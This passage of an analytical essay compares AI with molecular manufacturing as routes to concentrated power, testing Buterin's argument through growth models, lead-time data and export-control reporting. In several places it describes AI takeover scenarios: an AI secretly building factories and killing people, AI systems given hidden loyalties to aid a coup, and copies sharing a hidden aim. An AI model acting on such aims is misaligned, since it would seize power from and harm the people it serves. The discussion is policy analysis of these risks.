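In 2023, Buterin gave three main reasons for the exception. AI might become more capable than people and kill them all. If it didn't kill them, people might still end up as something like its pets, comfortable but with no say in what happens. A small elite might also use AI to rule everyone else permanently. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8 or 9 percent, down from about 10 percent the year before.

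Only the last of these reasons is about some people gaining power over others. In his 2025 essay, he summarized his main worry as "doom, or irreversible human disempowerment". Disempowerment could include dictatorship, but he also used the word to mean humanity as a whole losing power to AI.

Buterin also uses the fear of concentrated power to rule out some of the remedies. A single international project to build superintelligence might prevent a dangerous race, but he thought it could easily become a world government. In 2023 he ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let one group (a company, a government or an international body) have it ten years before everyone else. A majority chose delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. His followers are not a representative sample, but they evidently did not trust any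 of these groups with a monopoly.

Each reason for special care would remain without the other. If engineers proved that AI would always obey its owner, the fear of AI turning on people would largely go away, but the fear of dictatorship would get worse, because a dictator's AI would obey too. If AI could never help a small group control everyone else, an 8 percent chance of extinction would still be an excellent reason for special care.

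So Buterin's exception does not need the argument about power. He seems to think the argument could stand by itself, since he wrote that even readers who were not worried about extinction had other reasons to be scared. Comparing AI with molecular manufacturing can test that argument but can't show that the whole exception is mistaken.

### The case for treating the two alike

Writers on molecular manufacturing linked it with AI from the beginning. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler treated replicators and AI systems together as "engines of power". In his account, a state could discard its people only if it had both, with assemblers doing the physical work and AI doing the thinking. He still studies the two together, and in *About the Author* he describes his current research as covering AI's possible effects on manufacturing and international security.

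Gubrud went further in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, writing that information technology alone "may lead to essentially the same dilemmas" even if assemblers proved unworkable. The artificial general intelligence he had in mind could do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind, but it did not have to be conscious or resemble a person. He argued that an industry able to run without people could also build more of itself, though he expected ordinary factories to copy themselves much more slowly than molecular ones.

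Buterin himself has connected AI with nanotechnology. He told 80,000 Hours that the worst kind of AI race would be one in which somebody suddenly discovered a "magic leap", and his first example was nanotechnology. His other examples were a hundredfold increase in computing power and a better algorithm. He said that whoever made one of these discoveries could use it to make the others before anyone else, and then take over.

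Yet he makes no separate exception for nanotechnology in his 2023 essay. He mentions it only as a later part of "micro" physical defence, which for now mostly means protection against disease. But his reasons for treating AI as different could also apply to nanotechnology. He compared the arrival of AI to humans surpassing monkeys and to the origin of life, and added that the Industrial Revolution might be another comparable event because machines then surpassed people in physical strength. Factories that doubled every few days would bring a far more abrupt change than the Industrial Revolution did.

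Drexler's remedy also resembles the sort of plan that Buterin rejects for AI. Drexler wanted the democracies to keep unrestricted assemblers to themselves until shields were ready. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many people might accept their own government ruling the world, but would reconsider if the government were a major one picked at random. The same objection applies to a monopoly on nanofactories.

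None of this shows that the argument about power is sound for either technology. That depends on the five premises behind the forecast that one state would dominate: growth leads to more growth, output can be turned into military force, the lead lasts long enough, rivals cannot deter or copy the leader, and the leader needs few people.

### Does AI's growth feed on itself?

An AI model is a set of files, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Gubrud noted that copying a trained AI would avoid the 20 years it takes to educate a person. The number of copies can grow extremely fast, but only until the chips run out. Making and running more chips requires more factories and power stations, which currently take years to build.

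AI and robots might eventually build those too. Suppose a fully automated industry doubled once a year. A leader would need a head start of more than seven years to get the 147-to-1 advantage that a three-day head start gave in the earlier example, where nanofactories doubled every ten hours. In physical production, the premise is much stronger for nanofactories, if they would work as their designers hope.

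AI has another source of growth, because it can do research on better AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed this as

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If AI does most of the research, the effort increases as the AI gets better. Suppose it increases in proportion to the AI's ability. If further improvements are no harder than earlier ones, ability grows exponentially. If they get harder in proportion to ability, the two effects cancel and ability rises by a fixed amount each year. If they get easier, ability grows faster than exponentially.

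The first premise therefore holds for AI research only if AI gets better at research at least about as fast as the research gets harder. This condition doesn't apply to nanofactories, because they can double in number by making exact copies of a working design. But they can't improve the design without help from people or AI.

### Can AI become military force?

AI can do some military work without a new factory. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes superhuman AI arriving within a few years. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, governments in the scenario face hard security questions when AI masters hacking, which it does before mastering how to make biological weapons. Hacking needs only computers, and a biological weapon needs very little material.

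Controlling a country is harder because it takes soldiers or machines on the ground, and AI can design the machines much faster than ordinary factories can make them. *AI 2027* addresses this by having AI transform industry too. In its worst ending, an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. The scenario also lists nanobots as an emerging technology by 2030.

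Bostrom had already given a similar example in *Superintelligence*, in which an AI secretly prepares tiny factories around the world that then produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots everywhere at once. These stories about AI partly depend on molecular manufacturing, or something very like it, to turn intelligence into overwhelming force. They are less convincing if molecular manufacturing is impossible, although hacking, disease and ordinary drones would still be dangerous.

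### How a small lead could widen

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that what happens to a lead depends on the shape of growth. The ratio between AIs stays fixed if they all grow exponentially at the same rate, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead.

A simple equation shows why. Let x be one side's capability, and suppose that it grows according to

dx/dt = r × x^(1 + b),

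where r is a positive constant. Its percentage growth rate is then r × x^b. If b is zero, both sides grow at the same percentage rate, so a side that is 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. If b is positive, the stronger side also grows faster in percentage terms. If b is negative, the weaker side gradually closes the gap.

In the table below, the leader starts 10 percent ahead, and the rival's capability doubles in the first year. The faster growth uses b = 1.

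| Month | Ratio under exponential growth | Leader under faster growth | Rival under faster growth | Ratio under faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 12 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 18 | 1.1 to 1 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 1.1 to 1 | 13.2 | 6.0 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 21 | 1.1 to 1 | 29.3 | 8.0 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 21.5 | 1.1 to 1 | 75.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 to 1 |

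The equation would make the leader infinitely capable just before month 22, so something would have to slow the leader's growth before then. If that growth hit a limit at month 18, the leader would be ahead by only 1.6 to 1, because the lead becomes large only in the last few weeks before the equation reaches infinity.

The rival follows the same path as the leader, staying about 2.2 months behind throughout. A widening ratio therefore gives the leader a bigger advantage but no extra time to use it. To keep the advantage, the leader would have to act within those two months or find some way to stop the rival.

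Nanofactories could give a leader the same sort of brief, large advantage without faster-than-exponential growth, because their number might double every few hours. AI capabilities have not been doubling that quickly. In July 2025, Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* cited a trend in which the length of tasks that AI could do on its own doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a developer with a six-month lead would have AI that could do tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's could. Task length is a poor measure of military strength, but the figure suggests that a lead of a few months in AI would become decisive only if growth sped up a lot or somebody made a sudden leap.

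If one discovery multiplied the leader's computing power by 100, a rival whose computing power doubled every seven months would need nearly four years to catch up, unless it made or stole the same discovery.

Bostrom called this kind of lead a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. He thought the outcome would depend on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took hours, days or weeks, one project would probably finish before any other had properly begun. If it took many years, several would probably be under way at once. If it took months or a few years, he thought either was possible.

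The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, because turning new methods into useful applications takes time, and adopting them takes still more. If this is right, a few months' lead in AI will rarely be decisive, since rivals could catch up while the leader's army was still learning to use it. Nanofactories would face the same delay, although they could make the new equipment quickly.

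Governments might race even if they thought a decisive lead was unlikely. In a 2009 conference paper, "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", Carl Shulman argued that the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could push states either to race or to agree not to. A state that might lose everything to the winner has a strong reason to do either, and the reason to agree is stronger if haste could leave nobody in control of the AI. Gubrud had seen the fear of losing everything as the best reason to expect an arms race over assemblers, but the race he described did not involve a machine that might escape every side's control.

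### Could rivals deter or copy the leader?

In 2023 Buterin doubted that a balance among many powerful AIs would last, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead. He had seen in Ethereum how much work a balance takes. The most popular version of one important program ran on more than 70 percent of the network, and its share fell below 45 percent only after people made a deliberate effort to use other versions. In his 2025 response to *AI 2027*, he put more weight on what the weaker side could do.

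His main objection was that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else stays about the same. If the strongest AI could cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, ultraviolet lamps and air filters. He suggested that better air could reduce the spread of airborne disease fourfold, quick warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. He thought the combined 18-fold reduction would be enough to stop even measles from spreading.

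The defences would not have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not attack if the attack would probably go partly wrong. But Buterin admitted that the defences would fail if the leading AI controlled the local forces that protect people, hacked all their defences or persuaded them not to defend themselves. He also wrote that defence is unrealistic in precisely those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. His optimism assumes that the lead will stay small, so it can't be used to show this.

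His example also applies more easily to AI than to nanofactories. Air filters work against germs designed by people or by AI, but they would do nothing against a million tonnes of missiles. A rival to the first state with nanofactories would need its own fast-growing industry, or weapons that the first state could not destroy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, doubted that people would prepare in time. In a LessWrong discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he objected in general to hopes that defensive AI would stay ahead, though he had not yet read Buterin's essay. He asked why, if it usually did, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even Covid had not led governments to stop risky research on viruses, let alone invest heavily in fast defences. Governments spend far more readily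 on defence against armies than against diseases, so his examples may be less relevant to a military race, but they are a serious objection to Buterin's plan for air filters and early warning.

Rivals might also copy the leader. Buterin expects that anything possible on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop five years later. In January 2025, he noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a state-of-the-art model for $6 million. A California bill from the year before had defined the most powerful models as those costing more than $100 million to train. If copying stays that cheap, an AI leader has a few years at most before many others can do what it did. Phoenix's argument for a nanofactory monopoly had the same weakness, and he too concluded that the leader would have to act early.

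*My Takeaways From AI 2027* illustrates the danger of a lead with a hypothetical in which America has nuclear weapons and is willing to use them, and Russia has none. America would win any confrontation. But the main rivals in AI already have nuclear weapons, so a leader in AI or molecular manufacturing would have to overcome those weapons before it could dominate its rivals.

### Would the leader need many people?

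AI supports the fifth premise better than molecular manufacturing does. Buterin quoted a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", to explain why even harsh governments used to leave people some freedom. A ruler could not watch every village and had to rely on local officials, who did not always obey. Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle in the twentieth century. AI could also remove the limit on a ruler's attention, because it can monitor everyone at once.

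In 2023 OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees. Buterin feared that similar technology would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, control a whole country. He told 80,000 Hours that Russia already used cameras and facial recognition in this way, with police letting a protest go ahead, identifying the people who took part and arresting them days or months later.

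Rulers also depend on people who can refuse orders. Buterin credited such people with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the Berlin Wall to open. A robot army would remove that protection. He imagined a dictator getting drunk one evening, losing his temper at insults on Twitter, and sending robots across a border before midnight.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger inside a single country in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone attempting a coup has usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. They described three ways in which AI could make this unnecessary:

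- A head of state could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally.
- The people who build an AI could give it secret loyalties, which it would keep after the army or government started using it.
- A small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, hack or design weapons better than anyone else.

Their remedies include rules against AI helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions.

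The danger of exclusive access applies to nanofactories too. A few people with the only unrestricted factories, or whoever ran the central controller in Phoenix and Treder's plan, could arm themselves without funding from parliament or help from workers. The other two dangers mostly require AI, because a nanofactory can't run a ministry or decide whom to arrest.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that people and organizations will stay in control of AI and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. That would weaken the fifth premise if many people had to agree before an AI could act. It would weaken the premise much less if they all worked for the same ruler, or if a few of them could change the system without telling the others.

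### A class of technologies

On these premises, the argument about power applies to both technologies, but not equally in every respect. Nanofactories would be better at multiplying physical force, while AI is better at replacing the people who might refuse to use that force. For both, the weakest part of the argument is that the leader has to act before its rivals catch up, even though many of those rivals already have nuclear weapons.

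Someone who makes an exception for AI because of these premises is describing a class of technologies, and AI is only one possible member. The class would be small. Nuclear weapons convert easily into force, but they don't copy themselves, and a country can't govern its enemies with them. Germs copy themselves, but *Nanotechnology and International Security* gives good reasons to doubt that they could secure domination. A programmable germ would be dangerous to its makers, probably easy to defend against, and useless against an enemy whose machines did the fighting. Mature molecular manufacturing would fit the class much better, if anyone can build it and if the whole industrial system could double in days.

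If people think the old fears about nanofactories were exaggerated because rivals would copy the factories, or because nuclear weapons would deter the leader, then to be consistent they should also ask whether copying and deterrence would limit a leader in AI. If so, the case for treating AI as an exception has to rest mainly on extinction and loss of control. If not, some difference between AI and nanofactories must explain why.

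## Which differences could justify singling out AI?

Someone who fears that AI will concentrate power, but doesn't fear the same of mature molecular manufacturing, needs to point to a relevant difference. There are at least five candidates: AI already exists, it can replace people as well as tools, it might take power for itself, it spreads differently from a nanofactory, and it grows at a different speed. Some of these differences would make AI more likely than a nanofactory to concentrate power. Others are good reasons to be careful with AI even if power stayed widely spread, so they can't support an argument about concentrated power.

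### AI exists and the factory does not

AI now attracts far more money than molecular manufacturing. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), says the world spent about $103 billion on cloud computing infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), Snodin guessed that work aimed fairly directly at advanced nanotechnology received $10 million to $100 million a year. At an annual rate, the cloud figure is at least 4,000 times the nanotechnology figure, though cloud computing serves many purposes besides AI.

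Snodin gave a median date of 2110 for advanced nanotechnology, assuming it is feasible, and expected a long period of development with clear warning signs. People with limited time or political influence can therefore reasonably focus on AI. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen worries about dangerous technologies of every kind, but he wrote in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that he would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon.

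This argument about timing supports dealing with AI first, but it would no longer apply if somebody built a working nanofactory. Anyone who singles out AI on this basis should say in advance what would make them reconsider, such as the first fabricator that builds another fabricator.

That day might also come sooner than 2110. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and it lists new weapons of mass destruction among the results. Warning signs that would normally appear over decades might then appear over months. Waiting would also lose the chance to negotiate before any country has a monopoly to give up.

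### AI can do the work of people

A nanofactory makes whatever its design file describes, but somebody still has to design the weapon, choose the target and get other people to go along with the plan. AI could do the designing and planning, and with suitable robots it could do the fighting too. This difference matters for concentrated power, because a ruler who depends on fewer people has less reason to fear that they will refuse to go along.

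*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) compares a fully automated country with one that lives on oil. Rulers who get their money from oil wells can already ignore their citizens, and full automation could put every government in that position. Drexler had the same fear in 1986, but he thought rulers would need assemblers as well as AI. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thinks AI, robots and ordinary factories would be enough. If he is right, a ruler would need AI, but not molecular manufacturing, to stop depending on people.

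The difference is smaller for weapons than for policing. A ruler with nanofactories could get weapons by employing a few loyal engineers, or by buying or stealing finished designs, but could not run a police force with design files alone.

Robot soldiers are also much further away than AI planners, so for now even a ruler with the best AI in the world would still need human soldiers. According to *How fast could robot production scale up?*, by the research group Epoch AI, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, roughly the number of soldiers in one large army division, and few if any of them could do a soldier's job. Production was doubling every six months. At that rate, it would reach half a million a year in two and a half years. Epoch AI expects a shortage of precision gears to limit production at about that level until suppliers expand.

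Comparing AI with a nanofactory that has no AI to help it is also a little artificial. Any nanofactory built in the coming decades would appear in a world that already had capable AI, and its owner would use both. AI's ability to replace people is a good reason to think AI is more dangerous by itself, but not to ignore what a nanofactory would add.

### An AI might hold power itself

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the big question for him is whether AI is another tool, like the printing press, or a replacement for people. A nanofactory is clearly a tool. It has no aims, so even if one ran out of control, it would cause a disaster but would not rule over people.

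An AI that took power might keep it for longer than a human dictator, who grows old and depends on allies, because a program can run indefinitely and copy itself. Nuclear weapons might not deter it either, since they mainly threaten cities, which an AI might not care about. It would still have to care about power stations and data centres for as long as it needed them.

Nielsen thinks people overemphasize whether an AI obeys anyone. He thinks the main question is how much power the system gives its user or itself.

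He is right that an obedient AI could still serve a dictator, but a dictator with AI and an AI that rules by itself need different remedies. Giving several institutions access to the same powerful AI makes it harder for one person to use it to rule the others. The same policy would do nothing against an AI whose copies all shared a hidden aim, and might give it more places to act from. The possibility that an AI could rule is therefore best counted as a separate reason for caution, which does not apply to nanofactories.

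### Scarce chips and common materials

Developers need scarce chips and large data centres to train the best AI models and run them for many users. But a thief can copy the finished model, and a rival can imitate it by distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers.

AI depends on chips, but Snodin expected that a nanofactory might run on cheap, abundant materials, as long as they contained the right chemical elements. If so, no foreign supplier could hold up production by refusing to sell a rare part. Theft would also help a rival more. A country that stole an AI model but had only a tenth as many chips as the leader could run only about a tenth as many copies. If it stole a nanofactory instead, it could use it to make more, needing only energy, materials and time.

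Events in 2026 show how far a leader in AI can use the scarcity of chips to its advantage. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Chinese companies had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through large smuggling networks. It also reported that Anthropic had accused the Chinese company Moonshot and others of training on millions of exchanges with American models. In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that the spread of such training, known as distillation, could undercut the American controls on chips.

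The United States tightened those controls the same month by restricting Chinese developers' use of data centres abroad, while American developers made distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described this as a clampdown on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that important releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, were late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, which usually leaves about six months between major models, expected the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

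A leader in AI can lengthen its lead by refusing to sell to its rivals. Phoenix thought a leader in molecular manufacturing would have to bomb its rivals or watch them constantly. In this respect AI is better suited to a lasting monopoly, because governments will use export controls much more readily than they will start a war.

But the scarcity of chips also gives everyone else a way to limit AI, such as Buterin's proposed temporary cut in the world's computing power. Nanofactories would be much harder to find and count than chips. However, a limit on chips only restrains the leader if somebody else can enforce it. A government that leads in AI and also controls the supply of chips can use the scarcity against its rivals and exempt itself.

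Molecular manufacturing might also end the scarcity of chips. Snodin thought that cheaper and more powerful computers could be among its earliest important effects. Chip controls would no longer constrain a country that had nanofactories and a copy of a good AI model.

### How long AI leads have lasted

The best evidence against treating AI as a path to domination is that nobody has stayed far ahead for long. Epoch AI has compared American and Chinese models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

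| Source | Who is behind | Size of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the public ones but by 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

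A model's rank can also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world in July 2026, soon after its release, and ninth by September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In the same article, the researcher Samm Sacks called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". But the gap may be wider in skills with direct military uses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models.

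China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. China Daily is state-run and has a reason to stress such news. Even if the figure is right, a 3 percent gap on a test could represent weeks or years of work, depending on how fast scores are rising.

All these comparisons cover models that outsiders could use. A developer that kept its best system for itself, or for its government, could be further ahead than any of them show. So far, though, most companies have wanted to sell what they make.

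Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why selling AI would help other countries keep up. No country, including the United States, has most of the world's factories, machines and workers. American AI systems might therefore earn the most by telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Germany would then have the new robots and the factories that made the next ones. The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose money and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors. Forethought concluded that a leading country could probably outgrow everyone else only through a determined effort to stop others from copying its technology. It thought this effort would most likely come from a coalition of the United States and its allies that extended the existing controls on chips.

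A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* objected that spies and leaks work at human speed. If AI made a leader's research 100 times as fast, a rival that needed six months to steal and understand a secret would fall behind by 50 years of ordinary progress. This is the best reply to the evidence from 2026. Rivals have stayed within months of the leader while research has moved at a pace they could follow, but they may not keep up if AI takes over the research.

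### What a six-month lead would be worth

If production doubles every T, a head start of L gives the leader 2^(L/T) times its rival's production. Applying this to AI requires an estimate of how fast an economy run by AI and robots could grow. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought essay, estimated that robot factories could double about once a year with today's physical technology if AI did all the thinking.

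Binder reached the same figure by another method. He started with US government tables from 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. He then added the robots and chips needed to replace workers and calculated how fast the whole system could grow at most if it reinvested its output. It could double in about a year, or in well under two years if he allowed for construction time. An economy that gave half its output to consumers would double every 20 months. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also allowed for faster construction and better production methods, which reduced his central estimate of the doubling time to four to eight months.

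| Production system | Doubling time | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run economy without fossil fuels | Nearly 2 years | 1.2 to 1 |
| AI-run economy with today's methods | 1 year | 1.4 to 1 |
| AI-run economy with improved methods | 4 to 8 months | 1.7 to 1, up to 2.8 to 1 |
| Molecular manufacturing, whole system | 1 week | About 70 million to 1 |
| Phoenix's nanofactories, with unlimited power | 10 hours | A number with more than 130 digits |

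The leader could never reach the last two advantages, because it would run out of energy or materials first. They mean that a rival six months behind would only be starting when the leader had finished.

An advantage of 1.4 to 1 falls far short of that. In Lanchester's model of combat, the stronger side would lose about 29 percent of its weapons in destroying the other side's, and the model leaves out nuclear retaliation. Even the longest Chinese lag that Epoch AI measured, 14 months, would give the leader only a little more than twice its rival's production.

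When growth is this slow, how much industry a country starts with can matter more than when it starts. A country with twice as many factories as its rival would stay ahead unless the rival began a year earlier. If nanofactories doubled every ten hours, the rival would need only a ten-hour head start. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to build up industry. That could happen only if industry grew slowly enough for the loser of the AI race to catch up.

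The first years would be even slower, because the world has few robots and a limited supply of the machine tools needed to make more. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and then another two to double again. During the first doubling, a six-month lead would give the leader only about 9 percent more electricity.

Many people doubt that even a yearly doubling will happen. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 signs of explosive growth and had found no decisive evidence of it by July 2026. A note introducing a repost of Fin Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) objects that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder responds to one common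 doubt by arguing that a few jobs only humans can do would not hold up growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. If the doubters are right, AI-run industry will be even less like a nanofactory.

Speed is a reason to fear molecular manufacturing more than AI-run industry. A country with a self-copying factory could go from a laboratory demonstration to an enormous industry in a few months. No estimate has ordinary robots expanding industry nearly that fast.

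AI software can improve faster than factories can multiply. Sytsma reports that recent improvements in AI software have been equivalent to doubling the available computing power about every six months. If AI took over the research, that might fall to one or two months. A six-month lead, now worth a factor of two, would then be worth between 8 and 64. But rivals would copy some of the improvements, and Sytsma estimates the yearly growth of the gap that remains as

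λ ≈ θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4.

Here m is how many times faster the research becomes, s is the share of software progress that matters for the overall quality of the technology, and θ is the share of the speed-up that rivals fail to copy. The 1.4 is today's growth rate, the natural logarithm of 2 divided by half a year. Sytsma used 4 for m, a half for s and a quarter for θ. The gap then grows at a rate of about 0.53, or roughly 70 percent a year. If θ were a twentieth, the gap would grow by only 11 percent a year. The values of s and θ are assumptions, and nobody knows how much a rival could copy from a leader that was trying to stop it.

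Sytsma also ran thousands of simulations of two competing economies, giving the leader an initial advantage lasting 3 to 24 months. The lead faded in only 20 to 24 percent of runs, and this share hardly depended on how long the advantage lasted. A longer advantage mainly widened the final gap. The leader's income reached 100 times its rival's within 20 years in 39 to 46 percent of runs with a 3-month advantage, and in 58 to 62 percent with a 24-month advantage.

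These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma chose the assumptions for each run at random from very wide ranges and supposed that AI could fully replace human workers. The simulations show that a short lead need not fade, even if AI never improves itself, because a leader can earn more from using AI and spend the money on more hardware. But 20 years would give a rival plenty of time to copy the leader, find allies or build more nuclear weapons. The model also suggests that a follower does much better by responding while the gap is small, but with nanofactories the gap might stay small for only days.

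### Three coherent positions

One can consistently make an exception for AI alone if the reason is something only AI can do. The best such reasons are that an AI might rule for itself and that it could replace the people whose cooperation every ruler now needs. Those who take this position have to give up most of the argument that AI would let one country outproduce the rest, because nanofactories would be much better at that. They must also accept that the case for their exception will weaken if engineers learn to make AI reliably obedient.

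People who single out AI would also have to say what should happen if a country with safe, obedient AI built the first nanofactory. If they would want special controls on the nanofactory, AI is not the only technology they treat as an exception. Otherwise, they are trusting ordinary arms control to deal with an arsenal that could double in days.

Another option is to make an exception for any technology that meets the five premises of the domination argument. This covers molecular manufacturing in advance, along with anything similar that nobody has thought of yet. But AI would then be an exception only if the evidence showed that it met the premises. If leads stay at about seven months and AI-run factories take a year to double, AI may not qualify as a way for one country to dominate others, though it might still qualify as a way for a ruler to dominate a single country.

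People who prefer this position would need to decide which technologies the class includes. Suppose it included any technology that would let someone with a six-month lead produce three times as many weapons as a rival. Production would have to double in less than 3.8 months. Binder's estimate of a year is much too slow, but his fastest estimate, four months, is almost fast enough, so ordinary robots might qualify after a few improvements. Governments would also have to consider restricting some research on molecular manufacturing before anyone knew whether it would work, even though it might bring cheap energy, clean water and better medicine.

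Finally, people could try to limit power itself without naming any technologies. A constitution might forbid any one office to control all of a country's armed machines, whether soldiers, AI or nanofactories operated them. Courts, competition law and protection for whistleblowers already work roughly this way. This approach fits Nielsen's argument that danger comes from how much power a technology confers, and it also fits people's poor record of guessing which invention will matter next.

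Supporters of general rules must accept that such rules are often hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips or test the locks on a nanofactory, but they have no instrument for measuring power. The rules would also have to work faster than the technology. A legislature that meets every few months could monitor industries that double once a year, but it could not control factories that doubled every few days unless it had set limits beforehand. National laws also do not bind foreign governments, and an AI acting for itself would not treat any law as binding.

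Checks on the powerful can also conflict with Nielsen's main worry, that technology will let ordinary people or small groups cause catastrophes. Spreading control of AI or nanofactories as widely as possible would make a country harder for a dictator to take over, but it would also give many more people the means to do enormous damage. Anyone who wants to limit power without singling out particular technologies has to decide how much is too much for a government and for a private citizen.
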